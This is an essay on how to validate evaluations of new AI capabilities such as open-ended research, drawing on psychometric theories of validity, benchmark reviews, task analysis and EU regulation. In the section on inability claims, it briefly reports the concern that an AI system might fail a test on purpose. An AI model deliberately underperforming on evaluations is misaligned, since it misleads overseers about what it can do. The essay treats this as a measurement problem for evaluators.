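# Validating tests of new AI capabilities when the structure of the task is not yet known

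## What makes a test of an AI capability valid

In an AI evaluation, testers give a system a set of tasks, score the results and draw a conclusion about what the system can do. Developers and governments use such conclusions to decide whether to release a model, what to forbid it from doing and which work to give it. The conclusion nearly always goes beyond the tasks. For example, if a language model solves 90% of a set of programming exercises and its developer concludes that it can program, that claim covers many exercises that nobody ran. Validity is the term for what justifies the broader claim, and psychologists and educational researchers have argued over it for most of a century.

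For long-established skills, the case that a test is valid can rest partly on common knowledge. Teachers know roughly what long division involves, so they can look at a test of it and see what is missing. Some capabilities of the newest AI systems are less well understood, and open-ended research is the clearest example. It seems to involve choosing a question, noticing when a result is wrong and giving up a line of work that leads nowhere, but nobody has an agreed list of the parts or a rule for how they combine to produce success or failure. The parts and the rule together make up the *task structure*. Without it, testers have to measure a capability without knowing what it consists of, and the people who rely on the test want to know whether success on the kinds of task tested will carry over to other kinds.

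A *capability* is what a system can do across a range of tasks, as distinct from its score on one test. Psychologists use the wider word *construct* for the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure, and here the construct is usually a capability. An *item* is a single problem with a rule for marking the answer, and a *benchmark* is a collection of items with an overall score. A *criterion* is a result outside the test that people want the score to predict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses the popular benchmark GSM8K in similar terms. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems with short answers, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. A criterion might be how often the same model gets a shop's invoices right.

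### Kinds of validity and two ways to fail

*Content validity* is how fairly the test items represent the tasks the tester cares about. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later or separate result. *Construct validity* is how well evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of construct validity.

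Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just the coefficient and the conditions of the study. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations of the correlation become relevant. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. Cronbach and Meehl hold that testers must investigate which construct a test measures whenever they accept neither a criterion nor a defined universe of tasks as fully adequate to define what they are measuring, which is usually the case with a new AI capability.

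A test can fall short in two basic ways, both of which Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats as present to some extent in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of what the capability requires. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ because of something other than the capability. This can lower scores, as when a history test is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test by heart. Similar problems occur in tests of language models. A strict output format can lower a model's score even when its work is correct, and having seen the answers in training can raise it.

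What counts as irrelevant, however, depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that includes communication. This makes relevant skills hard to identify when the capability has not been analysed. If a system produces sound experiments but gets a low mark for an unreadable write-up, a tester who has not worked out what research involves cannot say whether the mark is a measurement error.

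### Two systems with the same score

An invented example shows how misleading a test can be when it omits a component of a capability. Suppose the capability has two components, A and B. Systems P and Q both succeed at A 90% of the time, but P succeeds at B 90% of the time and Q only 20%. The test consists of familiar tasks, which need only A. The new tasks need both components, and success at one is independent of success at the other, so a system's chance of completing a new task is the product of its two rates.

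| System | Success at A | Success at B | Familiar tasks (A only) | New tasks (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Q | 90% | 20% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |

The two systems score equally on the test, but P succeeds four and a half times as often as Q on the new tasks. The gap remains large even if successes at A and B are not independent. If they tend to occur together, or to exclude each other, P's rate on the new tasks can lie anywhere from 80% to 90% and Q's from 10% to 20%.

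A longer test would not help either. With 10,000 familiar items, the standard error of each score would be about 0.3 percentage points, but both systems would still score about 90%. A longer test would help a little if some of the items happened to need B. If one item in ten did, P would score 89.1% and Q 82.8%. A long test would detect that gap, but a tester who did not know about B would probably read it as a slight difference in general quality.

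Past success at prediction can make the problem worse. If twenty earlier systems were each exactly as good at B as at A, their scores on new tasks would equal the square of their scores on familiar tasks. A forecaster who found this rule would have excellent evidence of predictive validity and would expect Q to score 81% on the new tasks. But the rule held because A and B had always improved together, and the forecaster could not tell from scores on familiar tasks that Q was not equally good at both.

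### Three accounts of construct validity

For Cronbach and Meehl, saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of these laws a *nomological network*. The laws can connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. A tester derives a prediction from the network, for instance that scores on the new test will rise with one measure and be unrelated to another, and then collects the data. If the prediction fails, either the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was poorly done, and the data alone cannot settle which.

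The network can sometimes be used to estimate how much of the variance in test scores reflects the intended trait. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of .40 is .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the scores is irrelevant to creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that plausibly needs creativity, squaring .60 gives a tentative lower bound of 36%. This bound is tentative because the test and the problem may have something other than creativity in common.

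This account allows for new constructs, which Cronbach and Meehl expect to have few connections. They describe an investigator who starts with little more than a hunch and tries seven subtests of intelligence. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate with one another, while reaction time and two other measures do not fit the pattern, so the investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Further evidence supports this theory. Then a new kind of task, a block-design test with instructions in mime, turns out to depend strongly on the same common factor (a statistical dimension behind the correlations), which counts against the verbal theory even though it fitted every earlier task. Cronbach and Meehl therefore give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to many predictions about similar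 ones.

Their account requires people who use a test to accept substantially the same network, because public validation is impossible otherwise. This requirement is poorly met for new AI capabilities. If one laboratory counts the choice of question as part of research and another does not, evidence that convinces the first may not convince the second. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology few researchers follow the 1955 recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

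**An argument from scores to interpretations.** Messick applies validity to the meaning people give a test's scores, rather than to the test itself. He defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support particular interpretations and actions, and this judgement must also weigh the consequences of using the test. The educational researcher Michael Kane turned this idea into a working method, in which the tester writes out and defends each step from the marks to the claim. Typically one step goes from the marked answers to a score, another from the score to performance on similar items, and a third to performance outside the test. There may be a further step from the claim to a decision, which has its own assumptions.

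Applying Kane's method to P and Q quickly shows that the step from familiar tasks to new ones lacks support. The marking is fine, and 90% is a good estimate of performance on further tasks of the familiar kind. The tester can notice the gap without a finished theory of the capability, and can keep making the narrower claim about familiar tasks in the meantime. But Kane's method does not supply the missing reason to expect similar performance on new tasks. Whether two tasks are similar in the way that matters depends on what they require of the system.

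**Validity as causation.** *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the shortest definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A test can therefore be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is. Under this definition, someone testing an unanalysed capability has to ask whether "research ability" names one attribute, several, or none. The familiar tasks in the example are a valid test of A but not of B, and whether they measure "the capability" has no clear answer until someone says what that attribute is.

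The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts for large language models (LLMs) and recommends the first. He argues that the causal account asks for too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the ways that people associate with reasoning. To the objection that researchers may find the attribute by studying a model's internal mechanisms, he replies that they have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers. A stricter defender of the causal account might say that only humans should be described as having capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities is useful for describing and predicting what models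 do. If the defender instead identifies the capability with the behaviour itself, the account is no longer causal, since success on one kind of task does not cause success on another, and what remains is much like a nomological network.

Freiesleben argues that Messick and Kane say too little about what the construct is. In his view, they concentrate on what follows from a score, but the meaning of a contested term such as reasoning has to be fixed first. Kane grants that inferences about theoretical constructs typically require a network of relations. Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term has relations specific enough to pick it out. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas anyone can run one more benchmark on the same model, so the network for a model can become much richer. He would start the network from an established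 theory of human abilities and revise it as results come in.

A causal theorist can reply that models are unusually easy to experiment on. If a tester gives Q a correct result for component B every time, its score on the new tasks should rise from 18% to 90%, while P's should rise only from 81% to 90%. This experiment would give causal evidence about what a task requires without assuming that models contain a distinct faculty for research. Freiesleben's doubts about existence apply most strongly to broad terms like reasoning, and much less to components that a tester can supply or withhold. A follower of Kane can add that an evaluator often must decide before anyone agrees on a network, and that a narrow claim with its assumptions written out is better than a broad one that can't be made until the theory is developed.

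Benchmarks are easy to add, but they enrich a network only if their tasks differ in what they require. If a hundred new benchmarks all required component A and none required B, their scores would correlate strongly and the network would look sounder than before. Freiesleben seems right that a tester must say what a capability is related to before a score can count for or against it, but his argument for networks gives less help in choosing tasks that could expose a missing relation. He notes proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, using networks for the theory, arguments for the use of scores, and causes where someone can show them. For capabilities that have not been analysed, this division of labour looks more workable than choosing one account.

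### Knowing the processes and knowing the correlations

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of knowledge about a test that discussions of construct validity had conflated. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers. In Messick's summary, the researcher breaks a task down into component processes and reassembles them into a working model of how people do it. *Nomothetic span* is the test's network of correlations with other measures, including how many measures it correlates with and how strongly.

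A test can have plenty of one and little of the other. In the example of the twenty earlier systems, the familiar test had high nomothetic span, but the forecaster did not know why the correlations held. Such correlations support predictions as long as new systems and tasks resemble those that produced them, and they may be all that a user needs. For example, an insurer can base this year's prices on last year's claims without a theory of accidents, as long as the drivers stay much the same.

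Construct representation supports a riskier kind of prediction. Someone who knew that the new tasks need B, and had measured B separately, could have forecast Q's collapse without having seen any system collapse before. The forecast would have assumed that Q's 20% success rate at B in isolation holds when B is part of a longer task, and that the forecaster knew how A and B combine. If the system can retry B until it works and can recognise success, multiplying the success rates for A and B gives 18%, which is far too low. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success at B is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which would put Q at about 61% on the new tasks. A list of components is therefore only part of the task structure, and a tester who has the right list but combines the components incorrectly can miss by as much as the forecaster who had no list.

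Evidence about processes takes longer to get. Messick mentions asking people to think aloud as they work and modelling the steps behind their responses. In a similar spirit, Bean and colleagues suggest that annotators rate how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning each GSM8K problem demands. To produce such ratings, or demand profiles, annotators must know which demands to look for.

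### The circle, and Chang's way round it

A tester must know what a capability involves to choose valid tasks for it, but can learn this only by watching systems succeed and fail at tasks. This circularity arises in every account of validity, whether the tester is drawing up the network, judging which tasks are similar or identifying the attribute that causes the test results.

Sciences that now have excellent instruments once had the same problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, asks how anyone could have known that the first thermometers were accurate. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly with temperature. To check that, an investigator needs to know the temperatures, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

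Chang's answer is that the early investigators went round the circle repeatedly, improving their measurements each time, rather than breaking it at any one point. He calls this process epistemic iteration. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, which is crude but mostly gets the order right. Sensation gave them enough reason to trust simple instruments in which a fluid rose with warmth. Those instruments were steadier than the skin, and people soon used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a chilled hand and cool to a heated one, but the fluid in the instrument stands at a single level. With such instruments, investigators could look for events that always occur at the same reading, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and use these fixed points to put numbers on the scale.

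In the 1840s, thermometers with different fluids disagreed between the fixed points, and the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare them without assuming a theory of heat. He varied the construction of each type and checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities largely agreed. Air therefore became the better standard before temperature had a theoretical definition.

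Cronbach and Meehl had briefly used the same history, under the heading "bootstraps", to argue that a test may become more valid than the criterion first used to justify it. Their other example is Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements of children. Later, psychologists took the scores seriously even where the teachers disagreed.

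This is encouraging for AI capabilities, because it means a tester can begin with a poor test and a poor theory. But it depends on several conditions that held for heat and may not hold for a new capability. One is that the starting measure must be right more often than wrong. Human sensation was such a measure of temperature. Testers would need to check whether an expert's impression of a research report is such a measure of research ability, since a fluent report may mislead the expert in a consistent direction.

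The quantity being measured must also be a single thing. Temperature turned out to be one, so improvements in different instruments led to the same place. If "research ability" covers several abilities that don't always occur together in AI systems, successive refinements of a test may settle on whichever of them the first tasks happened to need. Regnault's test, which checks whether instruments agree, would not detect this. Twenty benchmarks that all require only ability A would agree with each other as closely as his air thermometers did, and ability B would remain unmeasured. Agreement between instruments is evidence that they measure something consistently, but it doesn't show that they measure everything the tester means by "research ability".

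Developers change their models in response to benchmarks, whereas water did not change when people began to measure its boiling point. A correction that took one generation of AI systems to learn may therefore be out of date for the next. Iteration also corrects errors only if some of the evidence comes from tasks that testers did not choose to fit their current theory. In the intelligence example, the surprising result came from a block-design test in mime, which a believer in the verbal theory would have had no reason to include. If testers pick every new task because it fits their present account of the capability, each round of testing will confirm that account.

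### How often benchmark makers give evidence

Bean and colleagues examined how well current practice meets these standards. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened the abstracts, with fair accuracy on a sample of 50 that humans had labelled, and left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer coded each article using a standard set of questions. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The percentages therefore show the general picture but are not precise.

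Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The standard was lenient, since an argument that the items came from real programming work could qualify. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Results were compared with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs in 35.2% of the articles, and with human performance in 32.4%.

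Few of the reviewed articles checked whether benchmark scores carry over to a more realistic setting. The review reported that 31.2% included such a comparison, but the published tally behind that figure includes 119 cases in which the reviewers had judged the benchmark to be realistic already. They recorded an actual comparison with results from a more realistic setting in only 23 cases, about one in twenty of the articles reviewed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets.

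The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own, and it ends before the long agent tasks of the past two years. Its findings don't show whether those tests are better. The findings about definitions probably apply to these tests too, because defining what to measure comes before choosing a format. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what the test was meant to measure, and the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. In 61.2% of the articles, the authors described their construct as a composite of several parts. Most of these articles reported the parts separately, unlike P and Q's tester, but separate scores do not show how the parts combine in a task that needs them all at once.

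## Stating the claim and drafting an account of the task

A claim about whether an agent can do AI research may be one of four kinds. An *existence claim* is that a system can do something at least once. A *rate claim* is that it succeeds a stated share of the time on a stated range of tasks. An *inability claim* is that it cannot do the thing at all. A *comparative claim* is that it does the thing better than another system. These claims require different evidence and different amounts of knowledge about the task, so the evaluator should choose one before deciding what to test.

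### What successes and failures establish

An existence claim requires the least detailed account of the task. If an agent produces one sound and original research result, and checkers confirm that it did so unaided, this shows that it can produce such a result, even if nobody has listed the abilities involved. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes demonstrated successes as a lower bound on what a system can do. One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again.

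For a rate claim, the evaluator must say which tasks the rate covers. If a system correctly answers 60 of 100 questions from a standard cybersecurity set, its rate on further questions from the same set probably lies between 50% and 70%. But real work does not come from a standard set, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, so applying the figure to real work assumes that the test questions are good proxies for it. To check that assumption, the evaluator needs some idea of which differences between tasks affect success.

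Failures are much weaker evidence for an inability claim than a success is for an existence claim. One success shows that some combination of prompt, tools and budget is enough, but an inability claim covers every combination, and a failure is evidence about only the one tried. Even under fixed conditions, 100 failures in 100 independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. An agent with a success rate of only 1% has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, which may be enough for a user who can recognise the success and discard the rest.

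Changing the conditions can make a much larger difference. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new harness (the software, tools and limits within which a model works during a test), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart use this case, now more than two years old, to argue that no evaluation based on observed behaviour can set an upper bound on a capability. They add that a system might fail on purpose.

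Their argument is convincing against unrestricted inability claims, but an evaluator often needs only a narrower one, such as "a skilled team with these tools could not get the agent to do this in a month". Barnett and Thiergart accept something similar in principle for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a dangerous capability, though they think current evaluations fall short of that. If every route to a result needs a certain component, and the agent fails at that component even with generous help, the evaluator also has a reason to expect failure on tasks nobody has run. This reasoning holds only if there is really no other route and the agent cannot pick up the missing skill from material it reads during the work, which Barnett and Thiergart consider hard to predict for a system with partial skills. Inability claims therefore need a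 fuller account of the task than other claims do.

A comparative claim requires both systems to attempt the same tasks with comparable tools and budgets. If one system is better at every component of a task, it should do better on the whole task however the components combine, as long as improving at a component never lowers overall performance. If each system is better at some components, the ranking depends on how the components combine.

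### Drafting the account from people's work

Official guidance gives little help with this stage. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, covers several formats of automated evaluation but not how evaluators should build their own. Industrial psychologists have a procedure for this stage called task analysis, which starts with people who already do the work.

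For AI research, an evaluator might interview a dozen researchers and ask each to go through two recent projects, one that succeeded and one that they gave up. The interviews should cover specific decisions, such as why they chose this hypothesis, what made a plot look wrong and who said it was time to stop, because general questions about what makes a good researcher tend to elicit maxims. The evaluator should also watch people at work, since experts often stop noticing the steps they take by habit. Lab notes and version histories also help because they preserve failed runs that the published paper omits.

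The evaluator then breaks the work into steps and marks those where projects most often fail as likely bottlenecks. Next comes a list of observations that would count for and against each component, written before any results are in. Without that list, it's too easy to explain any failure afterwards by blaming whichever component suits the theory. A first draft for the claim "an agent can conduct open-ended AI research" might look like this:

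| Component | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing hypotheses | Specialists who do not know the source rate the agent's questions as worth a month's work | The agent picks questions that published work has already answered |
| Engineering | The code runs the intended experiment, and a rerun gives the same result | The result disappears when someone fixes a bug |
| Interpreting results | The agent finds an error that the tester planted in the data | The agent reports the planted error as a discovery |
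| Abandoning dead ends | Given an approach that cannot work, the agent stops and explains why | The agent spends its whole budget on variations of the approach |
| Judging when work is good enough | The agent stops at about the point where reviewers would accept the work | The agent submits without a decisive control experiment |

A draft based on interviews will have gaps. Researchers won't mention abilities they take for granted, such as remembering what they decided yesterday or noticing that a data file is empty. An AI agent may lack these abilities, in which case they belong on the list. The evaluator may also have divided the task into the wrong components. For example, choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends might both depend on the same sense of what is promising, in which case the draft should have four components rather than five.

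The evaluator should keep at least two rival accounts of the task's structure and look for a prediction on which they disagree. If choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends both depend on the same sense of what is promising, agents that choose better hypotheses should also abandon dead ends sooner, even among agents with equal engineering skill. If they are separate abilities, some agents should be good at one and poor at the other.

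Fields with an established professional practice offer a better starting point. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for designing second-language lessons, has a validated taxonomy of 12 competencies and 31 subcompetencies that draws on the discipline's practices and frameworks.

### Two tools for getting from the draft to the claim

*Evidence-centred design* is a method for turning a draft like this into a test. Robert Mislevy and colleagues set it out for educational testing in 2003, and Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted it to benchmarks for language models. In their version, designers begin by stating what they will test, who will use the results and how. The original method then has five parts, which it calls models:

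- The student model lists the constructs that the test should measure. For the research agent, these are the five components.
- The task model describes a pool of tasks that draw out evidence about those constructs. A project with a planted data error would belong here.
- The presentation model fixes how the test-taker meets each task, which for an agent includes the prompt, tools and time limit.
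- The assembly model selects tasks from the pool and checks that they supply enough evidence about every construct. Thirty projects that an agent can finish without ever meeting a dead end would fail this check.
- The evidence model has two halves, one for scoring the work on each task and one for combining those scores into a result.

Liu and colleagues want designers to describe each choice they make in the corresponding parts of a benchmark, justify it with a hypothesis and support the hypothesis with theory or data. They tried their questions on three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found poorly defined capabilities and many choices without a justification. They also describe an earlier study of tests for stereotyping in which some items stated plain facts, such as that Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan. A model that prefers such a sentence has not shown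 a stereotype, so the score partly reflects something else. A designer who had to write down why each item was evidence of stereotyping would probably have noticed the problem with these items.

The second tool is Kane's chain of inferences, which helps check a test after it has been designed. To use it, the evaluator needs a more precise claim than "can conduct open-ended AI research". Suppose the claim is that the agent completes at least half of month-long projects on language models to a standard that specialists accept. Turning marks into a score assumes that the graders reward good research rather than fluent writing. Generalizing from the score to similar projects assumes that the test projects are a fair sample of a defined pool. Extending the claim to projects outside the pool assumes that they need the same components, combined in the same way, and this is the only inference that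 depends heavily on the account of the task. A laboratory that then gives the agent its own budget also assumes that the laboratory can tolerate the agent's failures.

People usually record the results of both tools in prose, in separate documents that go out of date at different times. In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) proposes a single machine-readable record of the construct. It would have numbered versions, hold competing breakdowns of the construct, and note whether experts have merely asserted each link or data have since confirmed or contested it. She designed it for tests of people and grants that such a record is not in itself evidence of validity, because a system can perfectly enforce a blueprint that is wrong. In AI research, most of the links would start out as assertions, and labelling them that way would at least keep later readers from mistaking them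 for findings.

### How the components combine

Suppose testers have measured two agents, R and S, on the five components. R scores 95% on engineering, 90% on choosing hypotheses, 90% on interpreting results, 85% on judging when work is good enough and only 20% on abandoning dead ends. S scores 60% on all five. Under a *bottleneck* structure, an agent's success on whole projects equals its lowest component score. Under a *compensating* structure, strengths offset weaknesses and success equals the average score. Under a third structure, success equals the product of the scores, as in the earlier example of systems P and Q.

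| Rule | R | S | R, after help with dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck (weakest component) | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Compensating (average) | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Product of all five | 13% | 8% | 39% |

The bottleneck rule puts S well ahead, but the compensating rule puts R ahead. Any claim about which agent is better therefore assumes something about how research is structured, even if the evaluator never mentions structure. The product rule also favours R, though it gives both agents low rates. As with the bottleneck rule, one bad score sharply lowers the result, but the product rule also counts S's five moderate weaknesses, each of which is a separate chance to fail.

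The last column of the table describes an experiment that could distinguish between the rules. A human supervisor tells R when to give up, which raises its score for abandoning dead ends from 20% to 60% and does not change its other scores. R's success on whole projects should then rise by 40 percentage points under the bottleneck rule, 8 under the compensating rule and 26 under the product rule. A single grade for a finished project reflects all the components, so it cannot distinguish between the rules unless agents with different profiles take part. Shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's work on the question of their own unpublished paper, produce this kind of grade.

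In research, hypothesis choice and engineering may compensate for each other, while interpretation may be a bottleneck. An agent with excellent engineering can test a hundred mediocre ideas quickly, which makes up for a poor choice of hypotheses. But if it cannot tell a data error from a discovery, faster engineering will only produce more false discoveries. The evaluator also has to decide whether the component scores are comparable, because the bottleneck rule assumes that 60% on one component means the same as 60% on another. If they are not comparable, a tester could make engineering look like the bottleneck just by writing harder engineering problems.

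Test designers often choose a rule for combining component scores without stating it. Averaging the scores, for example, assumes that a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) addresses a similar problem in the use of language models to label texts for social scientists. On Pita's account, a model should label a passage as expressing the moral value of care only if a being suffers, the author treats the suffering as morally relevant, the author takes a stance on it, and neighbouring values such as fairness have been ruled out. Averaging would be a mistake here because all four conditions must hold. Pita proposes testing each component separately, with a quotation from the text as evidence, and combining the results by a written rule that comes from the theory. When a label is wrong, a researcher can then see which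 component caused the error. No theory supplies such a rule for research, so an evaluator has to treat the rule as a hypothesis and test it.

### Borrowing a human taxonomy

An evaluator can start from a taxonomy that psychologists have built instead of drafting components from scratch. The leading candidate is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, the middle level contains broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a single general factor that accounts for the correlations among those capabilities.

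Freiesleben would start his network there, partly because the theory has unusually strong empirical support and partly because of how people use words. When people read that a model is good at "reasoning", they expect from it what they would expect from a person who reasons well. If testers define the word by its place in a theory of human abilities, their technical meaning stays close to what readers expect. The argument is weaker for tests of research, since the theory doesn't include the ability to abandon dead ends. The theory also models each broad capability as a weighted composite of narrow tasks, so an evaluator who adopts its scoring also lets high scores on some tasks make up for low scores on others.

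The main objection is that a test validated on people may measure something else in models. Psychologists say a test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if its items relate to the underlying quality in the same way in both. In the usual statistical model, the score on an item is an intercept, plus a loading times the test-taker's ability, plus noise. The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose an item has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 8 for people, but 40 and 2 for language models. Ignoring noise, a score of 70 indicates an ability of 7.5 in a person and 15 in a language model.

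In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that testers must check for invariance before treating a language model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's. A tester can do this by fitting the same statistical model separately to answers from people and from language models, then checking whether the parameters differ by more than chance would explain. Some forms of invariance are weaker, such as metric invariance, which requires equal loadings but allows the intercepts and the noise to differ.

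Questionnaires about personality and attitudes provide evidence that the objection is serious. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues that tested 56 language models on 29 psychological instruments. Many such instruments contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, and in the human samples the correlation between the two ranged from −.69 to −.82. In the models it ranged from +.61 to +.81, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the statement says, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

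These results don't automatically apply to ability tests, which have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't inflate their scores in the same way. But ability tests may fail for other reasons. Freiesleben notes that models' training text may contain the items of psychological tests. A test of how many digits someone can repeat measures a limit on human memory, but a language model usually has the digits in its input throughout the test.

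A test that fails strict invariance can still support some claims. Some researchers who compare cultures consider the requirement too severe, and *GYROval* cites an analysis in which a widely used index of human values lacked invariance across countries. How much invariance an evaluator needs depends on the claim. To say that a model reasons better than 80% of adults, the evaluator needs a test that works the same way for the model and for adults. To compare two models, the evaluator needs invariance only between those models, and a rate claim about a defined set of tasks may need none.

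Freiesleben and his critics disagree most about what to do when results from models contradict the human theory. He cites studies in which language models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the theory predicts that the two correlate. He advises doubting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for a single odd result, but as a standing policy it would lead researchers to discount the evidence most likely to show that the human theory doesn't fit models. For a new capability, it seems safer to take names and candidate components from the human taxonomy, but leave its weights, correlations and comparisons with people open until someone has tested them on models.

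### What a written validity case should contain

A validity case is a document that sets out a claim, the evidence for it and what follows if the evidence fails. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes one for AI systems that make claims about people, such as hiring software. An institution would state the claim behind a decision, give the evidence and explain the limits of its application. If the justification failed, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it had already made.

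They also show why the case should name rival explanations. If two accounts imply the same observations, more observations of that kind cannot decide between them. For example, the bottleneck and compensating rules give identical predictions for any agent with equal scores on all five components. Testing a thousand such agents would not show which rule is right, but testing a few agents with uneven scores, like R, could.

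Applied to a research agent, a validity case would contain at least the following:

- The exact claim, including which of the four kinds it is, the range of tasks, the harness, and the time and money available to the agent.
- The decision that the claim is meant to support, and the cost of being wrong.
- The account of the task, with its components, its combining rule, at least one rival structure and a result that would tell them apart.
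- The evidence for each step from the marks to the decision, with a plain statement wherever there is none.
- The results that counted against the claim, and the conditions that nobody tested.
- The findings that would lead the evaluator to narrow or withdraw the claim, and the decisions that someone would then have to reopen.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires some developers to write down part of this. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced general-purpose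 models and lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a potential source of systemic risk.

Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible within the test setting, for instance because the samples are large enough and the test data stayed out of training. External validity means that results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. Before releasing a model, signatories must also explain in a report why its risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must update the report if later developments materially undermine the external validity of the evaluations.

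These duties match several items in a validity case, including the limits of the evidence and the conditions for withdrawing a claim. But construct validity is not one of the three standards. A developer could run large, reproducible tests in varied, well-documented environments without saying what automating AI research consists of, and so without checking that the tests require all of it. The chapter does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the boundaries of a capability, which may expose a missing component by chance. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for the same three standards.

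The gap is most serious where the Code's safety chapter relies on claims that need a good account of the task. Developers who define risk tiers must base them on capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached, which is an inability claim. They must also add a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full capability. The chapter also lets developers treat a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. That is a comparative claim, and models with equal scores can still differ on a component that the benchmarks omit, as P and Q did. The other conditions are that the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. These reduce the danger only if someone has thought to look for that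 component. A signatory could still include an account of the task voluntarily, since the report must contain any information relevant to understanding the results of its risk analysis.

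## Exploring the capability and choosing test tasks

An evaluator who has written down a claim and a draft account of the task still has to decide which tasks to run. Opinion pollsters typically handle a similar problem by drawing names at random from a list of the population and calculating how far the sample is likely to differ from that population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will miss it entirely only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

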